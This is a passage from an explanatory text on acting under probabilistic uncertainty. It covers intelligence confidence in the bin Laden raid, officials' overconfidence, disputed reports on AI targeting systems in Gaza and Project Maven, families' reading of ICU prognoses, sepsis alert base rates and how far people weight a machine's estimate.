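### How much could the estimate change?

Intelligence agencies usually describe analytic confidence as low, medium or high. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that this doesn't help a leader choose. If the decision has to be made now, a 60% chance based on thin evidence is still a 60% chance. If the decision can wait, the leader needs to know how far and how soon new information could move the estimate, which they call its responsiveness. The duty officer's 30% flood forecast was highly responsive when a gauge reading due in five minutes would move it to either 5% or 55%.

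Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote three imaginary briefings for April 2011. All three put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 70%, but they differ in what analysts might learn within a month. Suppose that finding bin Laden is worth 100 and that any raid has a downside of 55, so the action threshold is 55%. Raiding immediately is worth 70 − 55 = 15 on average. The table shows the average value of waiting a month and raiding only if the estimate is still above 55%, ignoring the risk that bin Laden escapes in the meantime.

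| What the estimate could be in a month | Average value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | 15 |
| 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (a 20% chance) or zero (a 5% chance) | 18.75 |
| Still 70% (a 50% chance), 100% (a 35% chance) or zero (a 15% chance) | 23.25 |

In the first case, nothing analysts might learn would stop the raid, so there is no reason to wait. In the last, there is a 15% chance that analysts would discover bin Laden isn't there, which would prevent a useless raid. Waiting is then the better choice unless the loss from the delay exceeds 8.25.

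In each case, the possible future estimates average 70%, the same as the present one. They have to, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should raise it now. Asking about responsiveness can therefore also reveal that an analyst's present estimate doesn't make sense.

By spring 2011, the CIA had run out of practical ways to learn who was in the compound. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that this was the only major part of the uncertainty that had changed since the previous autumn, and that it determined when the raid took place.

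The paper contrasts this with 2007, when American analysts were virtually certain that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was a nuclear reactor meant for military use. President Bush chose not to attack it. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and the United States could keep gathering information without losing much. Bush's decision to wait despite near certainty and Obama's decision to act on what he thought were even odds both make sense once we account for the value of waiting.

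### Should a leader ignore the spread of estimates?

Many people would rather act on a known 60% than on a 60% that might really be 40% or 80%. Psychologists call this ambiguity aversion. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, people prefer betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles to betting on one with an unknown mixture. If they will pay extra to bet on red from the known urn, they seem to think the chance of red from the unknown urn is below 50%. But they will also pay extra to bet on black from the known urn, and the chances of red and black from the unknown urn can't both be below 50%.

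Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that leaders should be cautious about outcomes but should not adjust probabilities to reflect that caution. A cautious person might lower the estimated chance that bin Laden had been found but raise the estimated chance of a terrorist attack. An analyst who makes such adjustments is partly making the leader's decision, and the leader may then adjust the figure again.

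This argument is a good one about which choice has the best expected result, but a president also has to justify using force, and that depends partly on the quality of the evidence. Michael Hayden, then the director of the CIA, told Bush that the Syrian reactor was certainly part of a weapons programme, but that he had only low confidence in this because analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat and the United States would not strike. In their later paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser compare this to a criminal trial, where a jury should not convict someone who is probably guilty if there is no reliable evidence.

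Averaging also gives the wrong answer when advisers have independent evidence, as with the river gauge and the radar reading earlier. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that one country will attack another. One learns of secret weapons imports and raises the estimate to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. If the two discoveries are independent, someone who knew about both should estimate about 84%.

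This was less of a problem for Abbottabad, where Morell said everyone was "looking at the same things". But shared evidence can skew every estimate in the same direction. If the CIA had misunderstood the phone call that made it think the courier was working for al-Qaeda again, all the estimates would have been too high, and averaging them would not have corrected the error.

The spread of estimates can also prompt a useful question. Obama asked why the team leader was at 95% and Morell at 60%, which he might never have done if he had heard only "69%". Morell explained that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after a run of successes, while the failure in Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

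Friedman and Zeckhauser's first paper recommended giving the president one probability and one statement of responsiveness. Friedman later suggested a fuller briefing in a radio interview, WUSF's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*. The president would hear that the chance is 65%, that personal estimates range from 40% to 95%, and that after nine months and about 40 reviews the estimate is unlikely to improve much. This format is better because it takes a few seconds to say and gives the president a number to act on without hiding the disagreement.

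Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, said in the same programme that the agency had taught its analysts never to use numbers, for fear of sounding too certain. In the experiments described earlier, percentages did not make officers more willing to act, which suggests that this fear is exaggerated.

### Do officials notice the difference?

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials pay attention to these distinctions by surveying 223 military officers and civilian officials at the US National War College in 2016. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after reports of a terrorist plot.

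In the hostage case, analysts gave either a 60% or a 75% chance that five American hostages were in a compound. They also said whether they had a little or a lot of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed slightly or significantly, and whether further investigation could change their estimate substantially. The researchers varied these four statements at random. The officials rated, on seven-point scales, whether leaders should approve the plan, whether they should gather more information first, and whether the plan would be ethically troubling or hard to defend in public.

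The probability and all three kinds of confidence each affected at least two of the officials' four ratings. Responsiveness affected their willingness to wait about twice as much as it affected any other rating, as it should. But disagreement among the analysts also made officials want to wait, which Friedman and Zeckhauser had not expected. The table shows average support for gathering more information first.

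| | New information could change the estimate | New information would change little |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Disagreement among analysts made almost no difference to whether officials wanted to wait when new information could change the estimate, but when it couldn't, officials still wanted to wait if the analysts disagreed. This may not be a mistake, because "gathering information" could include asking the analysts why they disagree, which might take five minutes. But it would be a mistake for the duty officer to delay because two flood models give different answers if no new reading will arrive in time to show which is right.

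In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three kinds of confidence for each one. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the ratings differed in consistent ways across questions. Even untrained people can apparently tell whether an estimate has good evidence behind it, whether reasonable people would disagree with it, and whether more study would change it.

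The first experiment gave professionals probabilities like those in real briefings. But the analysts in its scenarios were human, and Friedman and Zeckhauser set no time limit. The results show that officials responded sensibly to most of the information, but they don't show that the information improved their decisions.

### How good are officials' own estimates?

Leaders often compare a probability they receive with their own hunch. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested such hunches using the largest public collection of probability estimates by national security officials. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officers and civilians from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgements while studying at four military colleges. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world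 combined.

The officials were overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain.

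The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 pairs of questions like this, they added up to 110%. Asking "Is bin Laden in the compound?" may therefore push estimates up a little, and it would be safer to ask how likely each possible occupant is to be there.

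Using words did not cure the overconfidence. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

A lesson that took officials an average of two minutes to read made their estimates more accurate. At the start of the survey, Friedman showed 689 randomly chosen officials how overconfident earlier groups had been and explained that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see the lesson. Nearly all of the improvement came from less extreme answers, which averaged 23 percentage points from 50% instead of 28.

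That is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than someone who always said 50%. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The size of the overconfidence also depends on the questions, because a survey with many surprising answers will make almost anyone look overconfident. People also put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. Friedman treats the results as a measure of first impressions, which matter most when officials have no time to think further.

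The results also make Obama's fifty-fifty look more reasonable. Friedman advises officials to treat a "likely" statement as closer to 60% than 90%, and to correct other people's advice in the same way. This correction would lower the advisers' average of 69% towards 60%, close to the 55% Obama gave on television. However, the CIA's analysts had studied the compound for months, and professional forecasts can err in the other direction. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts, which were underconfident, so a leader who received them should have moved them closer to 0% or 100%.

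The right correction therefore depends on the adviser's own record, which intelligence agencies seldom keep.

### What happens when a machine scores the targets?

A machine can rate thousands of possible targets faster than officers can check them. The best-known allegations concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used during the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said they had relied on its output when choosing people to bomb. One said they treated the output as if "it were a human decision", according to SiliconANGLE's *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (2024).

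The officers alleged that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. People with high scores became possible targets, and the list reportedly reached 37,000 names at one point. The officers said they knew the system was only 90% accurate, yet spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify these accounts. One officer told the Guardian, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage", and described doing dozens a day (UPI, 2024).

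The Israeli military denies much of this. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military says Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It says it does not use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that analysts must examine each target independently. A military spokesman said an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target.

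The two sides contradict each other about what Lavender does, but their accounts of how people used it are partly compatible. The rules may require an independent examination, and an officer with a long list may still spend twenty seconds on each name. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders can't fully check the reports without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

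If the allegations are right, people could easily have misread the score as a probability. A score of 80 based on matching characteristics can be read as an 80% chance that someone is a militant only if somebody has checked that the scores are calibrated.

"90% accurate" is ambiguous too. If it means that 90% of the people on the list were militants, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 who were not. But it could also mean that the system classifies 90% of all people correctly. For example, in a population of 100,000 that includes 2,000 militants, a system that is right about 90% of each group would flag 1,800 militants and 9,800 other people, so only about 16% of those flagged would be militants. Confirming that a target is a man would miss most of these errors.

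The Lavender accounts describe professionals reviewing a machine's output very quickly, a situation the experiments so far have not tested. But the facts are disputed, the machine's score may not have been a probability, and there is no comparison with officers who had more time or no score.

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video and satellite images. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) describes its role in the October 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim.

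A system can be very good at detecting vehicles and still provide no information about the chance that the people in them are fighters. An officer in the middle of a raid may not stop to distinguish between the two tasks.

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm to civilians or made targeting more accurate. The death toll was higher after Maven was introduced, but this doesn't show that Maven caused the deaths, since the fighting may have changed for other reasons. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified (Shabibi, 2026), so outsiders can't calculate how often its detections were right.

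In March, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer believed a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer's view does not establish that an AI system chose the school. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. An officer with twenty seconds can approve or reject a target but has almost no chance to find out whether the machine is wrong.

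## What do clinicians and families do with a numerical prognosis?

A doctor may tell a family that a relative has a 5% chance of survival. The doctor may also get a software alert that another patient is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Families often come away with a more hopeful figure than the doctor gave, and many know the doctor would disagree with it. Doctors can improve their own estimates with a computed one, but better estimates have not always changed treatment.

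### What does a family hear in "a 5% chance"?

Many patients in intensive care are too ill to make decisions, so a relative or friend, called a surrogate, decides for them. Lucas Zier, Douglas White and colleagues asked 80 surrogates at three San Francisco hospitals to read 16 statements about an imaginary patient's prognosis and mark what each one meant on a scale from 0% to 100%. The median answer was 90% for "90% chance of surviving" but 15% for "5% chance of surviving", which at least a quarter of the surrogates put at 40% or more. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that nearly two-thirds of surrogates interpreted the 5% chance too hopefully, and 40% of surrogates did so for a 50% chance.

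Careless answers could explain some of this, because someone who marks the scale at random has far more room above 5% than below it, which raises the average. But carelessness should also have lowered the readings of "90%", and it didn't. The surrogates seem to have understood the numbers well enough when the prognosis was good.

The researchers interviewed 15 surrogates whose interpretations had become too hopeful as the statements got grimmer. Some felt a need to express optimism, and others believed that the patient had qualities the doctor didn't know about. "We are talking about my father in this case, not just any patient," one participant said, although the researchers had explained that the statements were hypothetical. Another said, "They're not giving you a real figure." A relative's mark on the scale may therefore reflect what they were willing to put on paper as well as what they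 understood. A single percentage also can't record two attitudes at once, and GeriPal, a blog on the care of older and dying patients, points out that people facing a death can hope for survival while recognising at some level that the patient is dying.

### Do numbers work better than words?

Lee Char, Evans and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Trial of Two Methods to Disclose Prognosis*, showed each of 169 surrogates one of two videos of a doctor talking to the family of a hypothetical patient. In one, the doctor said the patient had about a 10% chance of surviving. In the other, the doctor said survival was "very unlikely". In both videos, the doctor then repeated the message as a chance of dying, according to Pallimed's *Randomized! Trial! of Prognotic Disclosure Methods!* (2010).

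Hearing the prognosis as a number rather than in words made no significant difference to surrogates' estimates. Those who heard "10%" thought on average that the doctor meant 17%, and those who heard "very unlikely" thought 16%. Their own estimates of the patient's chances averaged 22% and 26%, respectively. According to Pallimed, only half of the people who heard "10%" gave 10% as the doctor's view.

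In the intelligence experiments described earlier, putting numbers in the sentence greatly helped readers. Here the number was compared with unusually blunt words, since the doctor in the other video said outright that the patient was very likely to die. A percentage might still be clearer than "she may not make it", as Pallimed suggests. The surrogates also had more reason than someone reading about Afghanistan to resist the message, because the researchers had recruited them from the waiting room while their own relatives were in intensive care.

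Vague words mislead families. *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis* (Oppenheim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes an online experiment with 302 close relatives of people with severe lung disease. The participants imagined that their relative was in intensive care and they had asked the doctor what was most likely to happen. Each then watched one of four answers that real doctors had given in an earlier simulation. The doctors who gave these answers all expected the patient to die.

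One doctor answered directly that the patient would most likely not survive, while admitting that this wasn't certain. Another described what happens to similar patients, and a third described the patient's failing organs. After either of these answers, relatives' guesses of the doctor's survival estimate were about 10 percentage points higher than after the direct answer. The fourth doctor changed the subject to what the patient would want, and the guesses were 19 points higher. The direct answer took 12 seconds and the change of subject took 52, so changing the subject would not save time for a doctor in a hurry.

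About two-thirds of the relatives were confident they knew what the doctor thought, whichever answer they had heard. Asking a family "Is that clear?" will therefore miss many misunderstandings. Asking them to repeat the prognosis in their own words would be better.

Families differ in whether they want numbers. *Exploring the Experiences of Family Members*, a review of research on severe brain injuries, describes a study in which 82% of participants preferred exact figures. Other families did not want statistics and asked only for information about their own relative.

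### Misunderstanding, disbelief and hope

When a family is more hopeful than the doctor, they may have misunderstood the doctor's estimate, disagreed with it, or both. To measure each, researchers ask for the doctor's estimate, the guess at that estimate by the surrogate (the person making decisions for the patient), and the surrogate's own estimate. If the doctor estimates a 20% chance of survival, the surrogate thinks the doctor would say 50%, and the surrogate's own estimate is 90%, the misunderstanding is 30 points and the disagreement is 40.

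In *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis*, White, Ernecoff and colleagues compared survival estimates from 229 surrogates and 99 doctors caring for 174 real patients on ventilators. The doctor's and surrogate's estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points in 53% of cases, with the surrogate more hopeful in 43% of all cases and more pessimistic in 10%.

Complete figures were available for 110 of these large gaps. Of those, 65 involved both misunderstanding and disagreement, 38 involved only misunderstanding and 7 involved only disagreement. These counts may overstate misunderstanding, because the researchers counted any difference between the doctor's estimate and the surrogate's guess as misunderstanding, however small. About a fifth of the surrogates also did not report having discussed the prognosis yet, so some may not have been given an estimate.

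The researchers interviewed 71 surrogates who were more hopeful than the doctor. The most common reason, given by 34, was that hope might help the patient or protect the surrogate from distress. Another 24 thought the patient had strengths the doctor didn't know about, and 19 gave religious reasons. Explaining the percentage more clearly won't do much for someone who believes that staying hopeful keeps a patient alive.

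Kiker, Rutz Voumard and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis*, found a similar mixture of misunderstanding and disagreement among families of patients with severe brain injuries. They asked about the chance that the patient would be able to live independently in six months, and also asked doctors and nurses how well the family understood the prognosis. Families whose understanding was rated poor by nurses were more likely to have misunderstood the doctor, while those whose understanding was rated poor by doctors were more likely to disagree with the doctor. Explaining the same number again may therefore not help, because the family may already understand it and disagree.

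Meeting with a doctor can improve a family's understanding of the doctor's prognosis without changing the family's own. In *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU*, Vick, Berger and colleagues (2024) studied 137 real meetings between doctors and surrogates about patients who had been on ventilators for at least ten days. The typical error in surrogates' understanding of the doctor's estimate fell from 22 percentage points before the meeting to 15 afterwards. The surrogates' own median estimate of the chance of surviving a year barely changed, from 90% to 89.5%.

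| Study and outcome | Doctor's estimate | Family's guess at it | Family's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Char and colleagues: survival, video with a number | 10% | 17% | 22% |
| Kiker and colleagues: independence, real patients | 33% | 42% | 54% |
| Vick and colleagues: survival for a year, after a real meeting | 60% | 70% | 90% |

The first two rows give averages and the third gives medians, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable in size, but the order is the same in all three. The typical family knows it is more hopeful than the doctor but underestimates the difference.

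The meetings came from a trial of a web-based decision aid in 13 intensive care units. According to I.M. Matters' *Decision aid did not help surrogates, clinicians agree on treatment goals* (2019), the aid suggested a treatment goal based on surrogates' reports of the patient's values. Nearly all the surrogates chose a more aggressive goal than the one it suggested, and the aid did not bring them into closer agreement with clinicians.

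Doctors disagree about whether they should try to change this. White told UPMC, the medical centre where he works, that hope isn't bad in itself but becomes a problem when it leads to more invasive treatment for dying patients and delays care that could relieve their suffering. A concern raised on GeriPal is that undermining hope at such a time could harm the family and its relationship with the doctors. It helps to separate misunderstanding the medical estimate from disagreeing with it, because a doctor can make sure that the family knows the estimate without insisting that they accept it.

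### Why did computed estimates change so little in SUPPORT?

The largest test of giving doctors computed prognoses is still SUPPORT, a trial from the early 1990s. In *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, Connors, Dawson and colleagues first observed 4,301 patients with life-threatening illnesses at five American teaching hospitals. Almost half of the patients in the whole project died within six months. Only 47% of the doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, and doctors wrote nearly half of all do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death.

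The researchers then enrolled another 4,804 patients and randomly assigned groups of doctors to receive extra help or not. Doctors assigned to the extra help received estimates of a patient's chance of being alive on each day up to six months, of the likely result of resuscitation and of disability after two months. A specially trained nurse also met patients, families and doctors to find out what the patients wanted and help everyone plan. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) describes how the survival model was built and tested.

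The extra help changed almost nothing. Patients and doctors discussed resuscitation in 40% of cases with it and 37% without it. Orders not to resuscitate were no more common and came no earlier. Patients spent about as long in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before they died. Patients also reported no less pain and used as many hospital resources. Doctors may have become slightly better at knowing their patients' wishes about resuscitation, but chance could explain the difference.

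Connors and colleagues concluded that more opportunities to talk may not be enough to change established practice. *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*, the plan for a later project, mentions the theory that SUPPORT failed because it didn't change the system in which doctors worked. In most intensive care units, aggressive treatment continues unless someone decides to stop it, and a printed survival estimate doesn't require anyone to make that decision.

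The estimates also didn't include a threshold for action. A doctor can't decide whether to attempt resuscitation just from a 40% chance of living six months, because one patient might accept a painful treatment for that chance and another might refuse it. The nurse was supposed to find out what the patient wanted. The result is more discouraging because the doctors had help with both the probability and the patient's values.

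SUPPORT is unusually relevant to machine advice in emergencies because it gave professionals computed probabilities about real patients. But the decisions took days or weeks, and computers have since become much more familiar in hospital work.

### Do doctors use a machine's prognosis now?

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 American cancer doctors to read descriptions of three imaginary patients with advanced lung cancer and estimate how many months each would live. The doctors then reread each description, with one sentence added from an imaginary machine-learning algorithm, and estimated again.

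The sentence gave a range of months, compared the patient with the doctor's other patients, or did both. The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a third of the figure from an established prognostic index, which they had adjusted for newer treatments.

| What the doctors saw | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| The case alone | 55% |
| The case and a comparison, such as "a poor prognosis" | 57% |
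| The case and a range, such as 18 to 24 months | 82% |
| The case, a range and a comparison | 88% |

The comparison alone hardly helped, as one would expect, because a doctor can know that a patient is worse off than others without knowing how long any of them will live. The range helped a lot, but the researchers had centred it on the figure they would use to mark the answers, so a doctor who copied that figure would have scored perfectly. The experiment shows that doctors will use a machine's estimate, but not whether they would notice a bad one.

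Most of the doctors did not think they were relying on the algorithm, and they named it as the main reason for their estimate in only about a fifth of cases. Researchers have used a measure called weight of advice to study how far general practitioners move towards a machine's estimate. It is the share of the distance between the doctor's initial estimate and the machine's that the doctor covers. Parikh and colleagues did not calculate it.

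Seeing the algorithm's estimate changed about 1% of the doctors' decisions on whether to discuss the patient's wishes for future care, and even fewer of their decisions on referral to palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and distress. But the doctors had little reason to change their recommendations. For the patient with the worst prognosis, they had already recommended the discussion 98% of the time and the referral 94% of the time. Guidelines supported both for all three patients, however long they were likely to live. A decision that depended on the prognosis would have been a better test of the algorithm's influence.

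*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in nine cancer clinics that left less to the doctor's interpretation. An algorithm estimated each patient's chance of dying within six months, and patients with a chance of 10% or more went on a weekly list. On the morning of the appointment, the doctor also received a text reminder to talk about the patient's goals, unless the doctor had opted out. Doctors got weekly emails comparing how often they and their colleagues had these conversations.

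The researchers had already set the threshold and linked it to one action, so the doctors didn't have to decide what a 12% chance of death called for. Parikh and colleagues say that prompts like these have improved planning and palliative care even when doctors couldn't see how the algorithm worked, but that real deployments of prognostic algorithms have had mixed results. The clinics' doctors received lists, texts and comparisons with colleagues together, so any improvement can't be credited to the prediction alone.

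Risk categories can also affect decisions when each category suggests an action. *Impact of a Cellular Host-Response Sepsis Diagnostic on Clinical Decision Making* describes how emergency clinicians responded to imaginary patients and a blood test that put each patient in a risk category. They said the result changed 28% of their decisions and supported another 58%. A result in the highest category supported or changed 97% of decisions, compared with 69% for the middle category. A middle result may not have shifted clinicians' initial views. The clinicians judged the test's influence themselves, and the decisions they changed weren't necessarily better as a result.

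None of these three studies directly compared a percentage, a category and an alert. Their results are consistent with the explanation that a category helps when it indicates what to do, a figure helps when someone needs to estimate a quantity, and neither helps much when the decision is already made.

### What does a sepsis alert mean?

Hospital software often turns a risk score into an alert, which hides the probability altogether. Suppose that 2% of the patients on a ward have sepsis. The software has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it gives an alert for 80% of the patients with sepsis, and 90% specificity, meaning that it gives no alert for 90% of those without it. Here is what happens with 1,000 patients:

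| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No sepsis | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 patients with an alert (about 14%) have sepsis. Most alerts are false because sepsis is rare on the ward, just as most people flagged in the Lavender example were not militants. The alert is still informative because it raises the chance of sepsis from 2% to 14%, while the chance for a patient without an alert is below 0.5%.

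A 14% chance of sepsis after an alert easily justifies examining the patient, but it might not justify a treatment with serious risks. In a unit where 20% of patients have sepsis, the chance after an alert from equally accurate software would be 67%.

Real figures can be very close to the imaginary ones. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of a widely available model from the software company Epic on 31,951 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 14.5% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

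The model produces a score from 0 to 100 that isn't a probability. Alerts in the study began at a score of 25, but only 14.5% of the patients who scored 25 or more had sepsis, so anyone who read a score of 25 as a 25% chance would have overestimated the risk.

Those figures count each hospital stay once, but the model updates its score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues also checked predictions hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Only about 4% of these hourly positive predictions were right, or one for every 24 false alarms. Hospitals sometimes mute alerts temporarily to reduce interruptions. When the researchers simulated muting alerts for eight hours, the model was barely better than chance at identifying which patients would develop sepsis, probably because an early false alarm could silence a later warning that mattered.

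Alerts that came before sepsis typically came two hours before it. That is a more realistic deadline than the days families have, though still longer than the countdown in a later experiment on pathologists. But the software ran silently during the study, so these results from real wards show what the alerts would have been but not how clinicians would have responded.

Only a trial on working wards can show whether warnings help patients. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* summarises one such trial, EPOCH, which tested an early-warning score for children in hospital. Hospitals that used the score had fewer episodes of critical deterioration but no fewer deaths. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) sets out the plan for a multi-hospital trial of an AI system that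 predicts cardiac arrest.

### When is the patient different from the average?

Relatives who say that the patient isn't just a statistic have a point. A calibrated model can give the same figure to very different cases, as Adams did with the storms. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 30% chance of dying, but half of them are frail in a way that doesn't appear in their records. If 25 of the frail patients die and five of the others do, 30% was too low for the frail patients, whose risk was 50%, and too high for the rest, whose risk was 10%.

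A doctor who can see which patients are frail should depart from the model's estimate. Age can also be a reason to do so. Tuttle and colleagues found that about 23% of sepsis alerts for patients under 34 were correct, compared with 14% for patients over 69, although sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. Among patients who never developed sepsis, the software gave alerts for about a third of the older group and fewer than 1% of the younger group. An alert for a 25-year-old is therefore stronger evidence of sepsis than the overall figure suggests.

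It's easy to take this too far, because every patient is unusual in some way. The strengths that relatives describe may be real but have little effect on survival. In White and colleagues' study, surrogates' estimates were much better than guesses, but doctors' estimates had better discrimination. Given one patient who survived and one who died, the doctors would have given the survivor the better chance about 83% of the time, and the surrogates about 74%. *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, a study of 118 patients, also found that doctors predicted better than surrogates. The surrogates' performance depended partly on whether the researchers asked about death or survival.

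### How does treatment change the prediction?

The doctors' advantage may be smaller than it looks, because they can influence the outcome they are predicting. Of the 75 patients who died in White and colleagues' study, 66 died after life support was withdrawn. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* reports that in another large study, 92% of the patients who died in intensive care had limits placed on their life support first. A doctor who expects a patient to die may recommend stopping treatment, and the patient's death will then make the prediction look right. In many cases the prediction was right, but the records can't show which patients would have lived if treatment had continued.

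Decisions to stop treatment can hide large errors in a model that predicts survival. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, each has a 20% chance of surviving if treatment continues, but a model estimates 10%. The families of 80 patients decide to stop treatment, and all 80 die. Of the other 20 patients, four survive. The hospital's records now show a survival rate of 4%, so the model's estimate looks too high even though it was half the true figure. If engineers adjust the model to match these records, the next families will receive an even lower estimate.

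An alert that helps a patient can be counted as a false alarm. If a nurse responds to a warning and prompt treatment prevents a cardiac arrest, the records will show an alert with no cardiac arrest after it.

A prognosis should say what treatment it assumes. White and colleagues asked doctors and surrogates for the chance of survival "if the current plan of care stays the same". Kiker and colleagues asked about recovery from brain injury without stating that assumption, so a doctor who expected the family to stop treatment could have given a lower figure than a family who meant to continue, even if they agreed about the injury. A family deciding whether to continue needs the chance of survival with continued treatment, and a 5% figure doesn't give them that if it includes patients whose families chose to stop.

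## How far does a machine's figure pull a person's own estimate?

In most experiments where people make their own estimate and then see a machine's, they move less than halfway towards the machine's figure, even when the machine is much more accurate than they are. But the same person can also move too far on the same case, especially if they treat the machine's figure as new evidence when it rests on facts they have already considered.

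### How do researchers measure the pull?

To calculate the weight of advice mentioned earlier, researchers ask people for an estimate, show them the machine's and let them answer again. The weight is then

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the duty officer first puts the chance of a flood at 30%, then sees 70% from the model and settles on 50%. The weight given to the model's figure is (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted its figure.

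Measuring the pull requires the person's first estimate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that someone whose final figure is close to the model's may have changed their mind a great deal, or may have started there and not moved at all. The measure also becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the model's figure. For example, an officer who goes from 69% to 72% after seeing 70% has a weight of 3. Researchers therefore usually count any weight above 1 as 1.

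Anchoring means moving toward a figure farther than its information justifies. A good model's figure may justify a large move, so a weight of 0.5 doesn't show that the officer was anchored unless we also know how far the officer should have moved.

There is a standard answer for quantities, such as how high the river will rise. If neither the officer nor the model tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the model is

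human error variance / (human error variance + machine error variance),

where the variance is the average squared error. If the officer's typical (standard) error is 20 cm and the model's is 10 cm, the variances are 400 and 100, and the best weight is 400/500 = 0.8. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) derives the general rule for any number of advisers, which is to weight each in proportion to one divided by its error variance.

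With a weight of 0.8 on the model, the officer's typical error falls to about 9 cm. Copying the model would leave an error of 10 cm, which is still less than the 11 cm left by averaging the two estimates equally. If the officer and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the officer's own estimate deserves even less weight. When the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5, the best weight on the model is 1.

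### When do two 70% estimates make 84%?

Probabilities behave differently because two estimates can reinforce each other, as the river gauge and the radar reading did earlier. Suppose the trailer park floods in half of all storms like tonight's, and the officer and the model each put the chance at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If their evidence is independent, the officer should multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or about 84%, but if they relied on the same evidence, the answer is still 70%.

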